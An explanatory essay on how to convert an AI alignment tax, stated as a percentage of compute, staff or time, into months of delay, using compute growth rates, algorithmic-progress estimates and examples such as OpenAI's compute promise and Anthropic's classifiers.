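# How to convert an alignment tax into months of delay when AI capabilities grow fast

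## What an alignment tax is and why a percentage can be read as a delay

An alignment tax is the extra cost of making an AI system safe, compared with building an equally capable system without that effort. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, counts developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. At one extreme, there is no tax, so a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one and nobody has a reason to build the unsafe one. At the other, making a system safe uses up all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unsafe system and no system. According to the entry, the real tax probably lies somewhere in between.

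The idea goes back to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expressed it in units of time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) imagines two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one careful and one cutting every corner. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project would take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. A project that takes two years with corners cut would therefore take at least three if done carefully, and a six-year project would take at least eight. Yudkowsky supports these figures with analogies rather than measurements of AI projects. One is to NASA, which got almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line.

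Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, popularised the term in a 2019 talk and credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry lists the talk as the first recorded use and quotes Christiano's description of the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* (2019), a post of the same talk, that the tax there applies only to the work of giving a system the right aims. It excludes the work of making the system competent, which a developer with no interest in safety would do anyway.

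Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, getting developers to accept it or finding methods that lower it. Whether developers can bear it depends on their rivals. The standard objection to burdensome safety measures, as Gooen (2026) restates it in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, is that a laboratory bearing a large tax loses out to one bearing none. A laboratory with a long enough lead might bear the tax and still stay in front, but people usually state leads in months and taxes in percent. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial general intelligence, combines the two by calling the tax "a computational and temporal burden". Converting a percentage into months takes a little arithmetic and several assumptions, and the answer depends more on the assumptions.

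### Leike's three kinds of tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes by what the developer loses: performance, development effort or time. The paper's figures come from the years of GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT and are now out of date, but the division still holds.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. OpenAI found one when it trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The model did worse than before on some tests of question answering and translation. Leike suggested expressing such a loss as the extra computing the aligned model needs at run time to match the old score. If the model always has to produce two answers so that the developer can keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. For a case in which a tenth of all tasks need the best of four answers,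 Leike calculates a tax of 40 percent, but by the same rule it should be 30, because only three of the four answers are extra. A performance tax can also be negative. Human evaluators on average preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Development taxes include the cost of researchers' time, computing and human feedback. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT was 5 to 20 percent of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of the work did not depend on the model's size, so the same effort on a model ten times as expensive would have been 0.5 to 2 percent of that model's cost. Leike adds that, in practice, developers put more effort into aligning a more expensive model.

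A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time from the end of a model's main training run until a version is aligned well enough to release. In sequence, staff collect prompts and example answers, train the model on them, collect human comparisons of its outputs, train it again and test it. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of Leike's post, about three months was enough for a fairly good model because code and data could be reused. Leike did not expect reuse to keep the process this short for later models, because at some point more capable models would need different techniques.

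Only this last tax is already expressed in months. How much a delay matters depends on the kind of race. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. In its example where date decides everything, the first system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, would then lose. If AI takes over the economy gradually, over several decades, Kokotajlo thinks the date is mostly irrelevant. A delay in months is therefore most informative where developers expect an early arrival to bring a lasting advantage.

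### Compute, capability and position

Converting the other taxes requires a few more terms. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4.

*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall, due to better methods or data, in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects (Anson Ho, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, 2026).

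*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. If better methods halve the compute that a task requires, a training run of 10^26 FLOP does what 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have done with the old methods, so the developer's effective compute doubles with the same chips.

The *frontier* is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. One way to measure it is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the frontier in mid-September 2026 was 166, the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 next at 164.

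A *lead* is how much earlier one developer reaches a capability than another, and the later developer has a *lag* of the same length. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's lag, and therefore the American developers' lead over it, was about eight months.

### One doubling behind

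On a chart of training compute over time, drawn so that every doubling takes up the same height, compute that grows by a constant factor each year forms a straight rising line. If a second developer always has half as much compute, its line runs parallel to the first, one doubling lower. The vertical distance between the lines is the tax, and the horizontal distance is the delay. Here the delay is one doubling time, because the first developer reached any given level of compute that much earlier than the second.

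Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, so it doubles every six months. In January the first developer has 100 units and the second has 50. The first had 50 units the previous July, so the second is six months behind. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a developer with half the compute is 5.2 months behind.

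A developer that gives 10 percent of its training compute to safety has 90 units left out of every 100. If compute grows fivefold a year, or about 14 percent a month, going from 90 units to 100 takes about 24 days. As long as the developer keeps giving up the same 10 percent, the delay stays at 24 days rather than growing each year.

The doubling argument requires only that more compute reliably gives more capability and that two developers with equal compute and equal methods reach the same capability. It doesn't depend on how much capability each doubling adds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) tested a stricter claim, that capability rises with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales. It used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. It measured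 capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability. The estimates fell roughly on a straight line, and one common slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the paper does not call the result decisive because it covers only two families. The doubling argument still holds if the line flattens, so long as it keeps rising.

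When capabilities grow faster, a given percentage tax amounts to fewer months of delay, but each month of delay means giving up more capability. The table shows both effects for four growth rates.

| Growth of compute per year | Delay from having half the compute | Delay from having 10% less compute | Compute shortfall after a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 months | 1.8 months | 5.6% |
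| 4× | 6.0 months | 0.9 months | 10.9% |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.8 months | 12.6% |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 0.5 months | 17.5% |

As the third column shows, a tax that takes a constant share of compute causes a shorter delay when growth is faster, because growth makes up the shortfall sooner. The developer is still 10 percent short of compute in every row. Leike's time-to-deployment taxes, such as a fixed period of testing, put a developer further behind in compute as growth speeds up. One month of testing leaves it 5.6 percent short of a rival's compute when compute doubles each year, and 17.5 percent short when compute grows tenfold each year.

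A month's delay also leaves a larger gap in measured capability when progress is faster. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out. Epoch AI estimates a pace of 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Being a month behind the frontier means a gap of about half a point at the slower pace and nearly 1.2 points at the faster one.

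### What the tax slows

So far the two developers have differed only in training compute. Real developers with less compute do better than the chart suggests. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). At growth of five times a year, a tenfold gap takes 17 months to close. Yet CAISI measured a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek is a different company with its own budget. Still, one plausible reason for the shorter lag is that a developer short of compute can hire good researchers, copy published methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so its algorithms need not be as far behind as its compute.

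Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year. Together with fivefold growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 17.5 times a year and double every 2.9 months. If a tax halves a developer's training compute but leaves its algorithms alone, the delay is 2.9 months, not the 5.2 months that training compute alone takes to double. If the tax also halves the compute for experiments, the delay returns to 5.2 months in the long run, because in the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, better algorithms come from experiments, so fewer experiments mean worse algorithms.

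It matters just as much whether the tax lowers the level of compute or its growth rate. Suppose a developer's compute doubles each year while a rival's grows fourfold, and both start level. The developer is six months behind after one year and twelve months behind after two, and the gap keeps widening. Whitfill and colleagues studied this sort of slowdown using OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the slowdown delays AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. An ordinary safety budget takes a constant share of compute, so it doesn't slow growth in this way, but a tax whose share rises every year could.

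Converting a tax into a delay therefore requires stating what the tax is a percentage of and how long it applies. The duration matters because, as *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) argues, the spending that safety requires can rise or fall relative to spending on capability as a technology advances. The conversion also requires a growth rate and a rule for what the tax slows, whether that is training runs, experiments or the release date. The resulting delay can then be compared with the developer's lead. A delay of 24 days matters little to a developer eight months ahead of its nearest rival, but a developer three weeks ahead would lose first place.

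## Stating the tax in a form that can be converted

### Choosing the base

A developer that says it devotes 20 percent to safety may mean 20 percent of a final training run, its research compute, the compute that serves users, its staff or its calendar time. *Research compute* is all the compute a developer uses for research and development. It includes experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, as well as the final training runs that produce released models.

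These bases differ greatly in size. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference (running finished models for users). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. If that proportion held in 2025, out of every 100 units of OpenAI's compute, about 50 served users, about 45 went to experiments and other research, and about 5 went to final training runs.

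| 20% of... | Units out of 100 | Relative to final training runs | Relative to research compute | Relative to all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs (5 units) | 1 | 20% | 2% | 1% |
| Research compute (50 units) | 10 | 200% | 20% | 10% |
| Compute for serving users (50 units) | 10 | 200% | 20% | 10% |
| All compute (100 units) | 20 | 400% | 40% | 20% |

A 20 percent tax on final training runs takes only 2 percent of research compute. A developer that used 20 percent of all its compute for safety would use four times as much for safety as for final training runs.

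The share of compute that goes to research is uncertain. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025 and $6.05 billion towards the cost of revenue, which is probably mostly the cost of serving users. If all of that money bought compute, and OpenAI's spending with other suppliers was split the same way, research took 64 percent of the total rather than half. Then 20 percent of all compute would be 31 percent of research compute rather than 40 percent.

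The proportion for final runs rests on an assumption too. Epoch AI counts $5 billion as OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but $2 billion of that comes from doubling a reported $1 billion, on the guess that OpenAI's accountants had spread the cost over two years. Without the doubling, final runs would have taken 12 percent. The proportion also differs between companies. Denain and Wu put it at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai (Zhipu AI), with wide margins of error. All these figures are proportions of spending. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

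Percentages of money need even more care, because they depend on which spending is counted. OpenAI's total research and development expense in 2025 was $19.18 billion, including salaries. A fifth of that is $3.84 billion, which equals 36 percent of what OpenAI paid Microsoft for research and development.

A tax stated as a share of staff has to be converted separately from a tax on compute. Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else besides compute. A fifth of the second figure is $580 million, or 14 percent of the research compute bill. But moving a fifth of the researchers to safety doesn't move any compute, so it delays capabilities only to the extent that progress was limited by people rather than compute. A tax stated as a percentage of calendar time is simpler to convert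 because it doesn't require a growth rate. Yudkowsky's 50 percent tax on a two-year project is a delay of 12 months.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for the public to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's own. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research still took 60 percent of Anthropic's compute, as in 2025, that was 3.6 percent of the total. One week is a short sample, since a single large experiment could move the figure, but a reader at least knows which total to multiply the percentage by. Company totals are less useful. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini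 (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, but that sum covers all uses and doesn't show how much went to research.

The delay also depends on which activity gives up the compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, extra safety compute delays new capabilities if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from the customers' share. In the split above, taking 10 units from serving users would therefore cause no delay, while taking them from research would cut research compute by a fifth.

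Gan assumes that the laboratory has already committed to its stock of compute. A developer that pays for next year's chips out of this year's sales would probably lose some time either way. A developer also cannot move all of its serving compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that developers may not control the chips on which cloud companies run their models for other customers. These chips made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

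### Share or overhead

A *safety share*, written s, is the fraction of a fixed budget that goes to safety. An *overhead*, written t, is the extra spending needed to get the same result, as a fraction of the untaxed cost. With a budget of 100 and a safety share of 20 percent, 80 is left for capability. To get back to 100 for capability while still giving safety its 20 percent, the developer needs a budget of 125, because 80 percent of 125 is 100. A 20 percent share is therefore a 25 percent overhead. In general:

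t = s / (1 − s), and s = t / (1 + t)

The share and the overhead are nearly equal when small, but the overhead grows faster and can exceed 100 percent, which the share never can. A 5 percent share is a 5.3 percent overhead, a 50 percent share is a 100 percent overhead, and an 80 percent share is a 400 percent overhead.

Two figures from OpenAI show how easily a reader could confuse a share of total compute with an overhead. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) says that safety reasoning, in which a model checks content against a written policy, took up to 16 percent of total compute in some launches. In August 2026, OpenAI put the compute overhead of new safety monitoring at about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The two ratios are almost the same, even though 20 is a quarter larger than 16, because a 16 percent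 share of total compute is a 19 percent overhead on the rest. The amounts of compute are also similar only if the two percentages apply to similar bases.

The right form depends on whether the developer can buy more compute. If it can, the overhead gives the extra spending needed, and there may be no delay. If it can't, because chips are scarce or the money has run out, the safety work has to fit inside the existing budget, and the share gives the fraction of compute that capability work loses. With a budget of 100 units, a 50 percent overhead leaves 67 for capability, but someone who mistook it for a 50 percent share would calculate 50.

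### Fixed or proportional cost

Some safety work costs about the same whatever the size of the model, and some costs more for larger models. The work on InstructGPT was mostly of the fixed kind, so Leike's guess of 5 to 20 percent of GPT-3's cost can't be applied as a percentage to a current model.

Most real safety budgets probably contain both fixed and proportional costs. Suppose a developer spends 5 units on work that does not depend on model size, such as writing policies and building test software, plus 2 percent of whatever the model costs. Safety takes 7 percent of a budget of 100 units, 3 percent of 500, and 2.2 percent of 2,500. Applying the first percentage to the largest model would overstate its tax about threefold. Percentages from two model generations are enough to separate the fixed and proportional parts, provided that the developer did the same kind of work both times.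 If the percentage hardly falls while budgets multiply, either the cost is proportional or, as Leike expected, the developer has chosen to do more safety work.

A large percentage tax can also apply to only a small part of the budget. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* supposes that having AI systems do alignment research would cost 1 percent of the development budget without a tax. A 1,000 percent tax adds ten times that cost, bringing the research to 11 percent of the budget. Applying the 1,000 percent to the whole budget would wrongly imply that safety made development eleven times as expensive. Leike adds the condition that the performance tax must not be much higher in the next generation than in the current one, or the taxes will compound.

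Leike's other case is a single discovery, a method of alignment that keeps working however capable AI becomes. Its cost is a sum of money that people either can or can't raise in time, and a percentage of any one model's budget would be a poor measure of it. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax on the systems making the discovery might be acceptable in this case.

A promise can turn from one kind of cost into the other as a company grows. In July 2023 OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team that would work on controlling AI smarter than people. According to sources in Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), the team never got close to this amount. One source said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20 percent or 5 percent in each of the four years.

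The words "to date" matter even more than the period, because they tie the promise to a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If the 2023 figure roughly matches what OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, 20 percent was about 20,600 chips, or 1.2 percent of the compute it used at the end of 2025. On the 5 percent reading, the promised share of that 2025 compute was 0.3 percent.

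### What a rival would spend anyway

A tax puts a developer behind its rivals only if they don't bear it too. Training a model to follow instructions is part of alignment, but most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, and Leike thought they probably would have even if OpenAI had spent much more compute on running the untuned ones. Any company that wants customers would therefore do this training, so it causes no lag behind a commercial rival, however much it costs.

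The opposite case is a precaution that rivals skip. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and these measures blocked some legitimate uses. More people adopted the two competitors, although Leike warns that the products differed in other ways. If a law had required the same measures of all three, they would still have burdened OpenAI but wouldn't have put it at a disadvantage.

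Suppose two developers have equal research compute, and the careful one uses 20 percent of it for safety while its rival uses 5 percent. They have 80 and 95 percent left for other work, so the careful one has 15.8 percent less than its rival. That is the figure to convert into months, rather than 20 percent. If the careful developer's safety share is s and its rival's is r, the shortfall is 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − r). Anthropic's 6 percent is therefore an upper limit on its shortfall from safety work, if its rivals have equal budgets. The shortfall is smaller if the rivals also do safety work, or if some of Anthropic's safety work also improves its models.

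### Counting extra answers

Leike also counts only what is additional, measuring a performance tax as extra computing at run time. In best-of-n, a model generates n answers and keeps the best one, so n − 1 of them are extra. If it does this on a fraction f of tasks, the overhead is f × (n − 1).

For Leike's case of best-of-4 on a tenth of tasks, the formula gives 0.1 × 3, or the corrected 30 percent. A reader of Leike's post got the same figure by counting answers. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and 10 need four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100. The 30 extra answers are 23 percent of the new total.

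The formula assumes that all tasks use the same amount of compute. If the tenth of tasks that need extra answers are five times as long as the rest, 100 tasks take 90 + 50 = 140 units of compute without the tax, and the extra answers add 150, an overhead of 107 percent. The formula also leaves out the compute used to choose the best answer. The overhead is a percentage of serving compute, so converting it into months takes a further step.

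### Safeguards in use

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are models that watch conversations for *jailbreaks*, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to compute, and that the new version would add about 1 percent if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. The post also reports "a 50% increase in compute" for an intermediate design, the exchange classifier. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured that 50 percent against the earlier safeguard, though a reader could easily take it to mean half of the model's own compute. Starting from the first version's 23.7 percent and applying the paper's ratios in turn gives a rough overhead for each design.

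| Design | Reported cost | Rough overhead on the model's compute |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% of the model's compute | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt | 50% more than the first version | 36% |
| Two stages, a cheap filter before a costlier one | 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier | 6.6% |
| Two stages, with a probe that reuses the model's own computations | over 40 times less than the exchange classifier | 0.9% |

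The last line agrees with Anthropic's 1 percent, which suggests that the ratios are consistent, although the company tested the designs on different models. The overhead would probably be higher on a model that uses less compute than Opus, since a separate classifier uses about the same amount whichever model it protects. The compute figures also leave out a small performance tax. The first version refused an extra 0.38 percent of harmless requests, and the newest refuses 0.05 percent.

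This overhead applies to serving users. In the OpenAI-like split of 50 units for users and 50 for research, it would have been about 12 units for the first version and is half a unit for the newest. None of it has to come out of research.

OpenAI's two figures are harder to interpret. The 16 percent for safety reasoning was a peak, and the average over a model's life could be well below it, because OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and heavy checking, then adjusts them as it learns the risks. In the same split, the 20 percent overhead for monitoring would be 1 unit if it applied only to final training runs and 10 units if it applied to all research compute.

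### Signs that a percentage is not ready to convert

- It is a percentage of "compute" or "resources", and nobody says which compute or whose.
- It comes with "up to" or "as high as", which makes it a peak, and there is no average.
- It compares a safeguard with an older safeguard, as "40 times cheaper" does, and the older one's cost is missing.
- It refers to a budget or a stock of chips at a past date, or covers several years without a yearly amount.
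- It is large, and the source doesn't make clear whether the total includes the safety work.
- It covers everything a company calls safety, including work that its competitors also pay for.

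## Choosing the growth rates for compute and algorithms

Converting a tax into a delay requires a growth rate for compute and usually another for algorithms. A *growth rate*, g, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. Because the factors multiply, the growth rates add. If training compute grows 4.5-fold in a year (g = 1.50) and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective (g = 1.10), effective compute grows 13.5-fold (g = 2.60). The doubling time in months is 8.3 divided by g, or 5.5 months for compute alone and 3.2 months for effective compute.

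### Four to five times a year

The usual figure for growth in training compute, four to five times a year, comes from an Epoch AI study of models released between 2010 and May 2024. The researchers estimated each model's training compute and fitted a line to its logarithm against release date, so the slope gives the growth rate. They repeated this for several groups of models.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
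|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6× |
| Ten largest at any date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at any date | after 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3× |
| OpenAI's largest models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5× | 3 to 10× |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 5× | 4 to 6× |
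| Meta's largest models | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7× | 5 to 10× |

The rate for the largest models depends on the start date. Growth slowed around 2018, possibly because developers had by then caught up with the chips already available to them. The rate also depends on whether we count AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute to simulate games. The figure of 4.2 leaves them out, and including them lowers it to 3.3. Compute for language models as a whole grew much faster, about 9.5 times a year from 2017, but they started small. That growth slowed once they had caught up with the largest models of other kinds in about 2020.

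Three well-known models provide a simple check on the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Its estimates are 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, from December 2023. Training compute therefore grew by a factor of 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Gemini Ultra.

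Epoch AI reports that compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Choosing a rate between fourfold and fivefold matters little, because it changes the delay from having half the compute by less than a month.

### Chips, run lengths and building times

Epoch AI traces the growth since 2018 to three causes. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips for a large training run, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and moved to chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest.

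Training runs can't keep getting longer, because beyond a certain length a developer does better to wait for better chips and algorithms and then train for less time. In a model from Epoch AI, the longest worthwhile run, in years, is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and of chip performance per dollar. If algorithms improve threefold a year (g = 1.10) and chips 1.35-fold (g = 0.30), the limit is 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the limit is 4.6 months. Run lengths have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, give or take two years. Growth in training compute would then fall from a factor of five a year to about 3.6, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

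The supply of chips is also growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts growth in total capacity at 2.6 times for a single recent year. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the world's total will tend towards the same rate.

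Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at the end of 2025 the company was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If they had half, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the world's grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, they would be using all of it in about one and a half to three and a half years.

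Money is not yet limiting the growth of compute. Spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year, so if rental prices fall as fast as chip prices, OpenAI's threefold growth in spending would buy about 4.5 times as much compute each year.

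In 2025, Epoch AI argued that building times would slow growth in compute. A developer can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a new data centre takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year between planning a model and releasing it. If past trends continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer building times would delay it to about 2035.

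This slowdown is hard to see in OpenAI's budget so far. Epoch AI reports that by September 2026 the company had committed about $50 billion to compute for the year, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Construction can also go much faster than usual; xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

### The largest runs since Grok 4

Epoch AI expected that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if total compute slowed, because developers could give them a larger share of it. But in September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was on trend: the largest runs had grown an average of 4.3 times a year since GPT-3. If they had then grown 4.5 times a year, the largest run by September 2026 would have taken about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Including those 14 flat months lowers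 average growth since GPT-3 to about 3.2 times a year.

A larger run may exist, since the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. But the little that Anthropic has published suggests smaller runs than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, these include models that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers later stages of training as well as *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For comparison, Epoch AI had guessed 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model.

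"Most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, probably used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that its next larger model will use about 1.5 × 10^27. That would be three times as much as Grok 4 used, about a year and a half later, so compute would have roughly doubled each year.

A lack of chips was not why developers stopped. At the end of 2025, the largest data centre could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). That is at least 4 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so the data centre could have repeated Grok 4's training in about five weeks.

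Developers chose instead to use the compute mainly for experiments and the later stages of training. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Developers use experiments to learn which methods will work before they commit to a long and costly run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of committing too early. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

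For a tax on research compute, the growth of research compute is a better guide than growth in the size of the largest training run. OpenAI's research spending rose 1.8 times in 2025. If each dollar also bought 1.5 times as much performance, its research compute would have grown about 2.7 times. OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled, but a smaller share of it went to research than the year before. Growth of 4.5 times a year may therefore be too high for OpenAI's research compute. With growth of three times a year, halving research compute causes a delay of 7.6 months, compared with 5.5 months at the higher rate.

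Models have still kept improving. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows that Anthropic's *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has fallen over time. OpenAI's has fallen too. If the largest runs have hardly grown since mid-2025, most of the recent improvement must have come from better algorithms, better data and more use of the later stages of training.

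### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Most estimates start from a list of models with each one's release date, training compute and benchmark scores. One method is to pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that compute falls. But a line fitted to a handful of models can have almost any slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

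The other common method is to fit an equation relating compute, date and performance across many models. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) used this method, and its estimate was the standard figure for some time. The paper found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Over the whole period, training became about 22,000 times as efficient. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before the first reasoning models, so it describes past progress better than the current rate.

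It also makes the doubtful assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date. The developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, and the equation can't easily separate the effects of the two. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho now accepts that growth could have been as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate, or faster than it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using the method that now underlies the ECI. Then, like Whitfill and colleagues, they compared models that differ in training compute but not in methods, using three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units when the natural logarithm of compute rose by one.

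Among frontier models, capability rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives a growth rate of 1.77, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. Among the models that were most capable for their compute at each date, it fell about ninefold a year.

The result depends heavily on which Llama family is used to estimate the 0.168. The Llama 2 models give fourfold algorithmic progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold. Capability rose least with compute in the Llama 3.1 family, so more of the frontier's progress is attributed to algorithms. Allowing for such differences, Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50 times a year.

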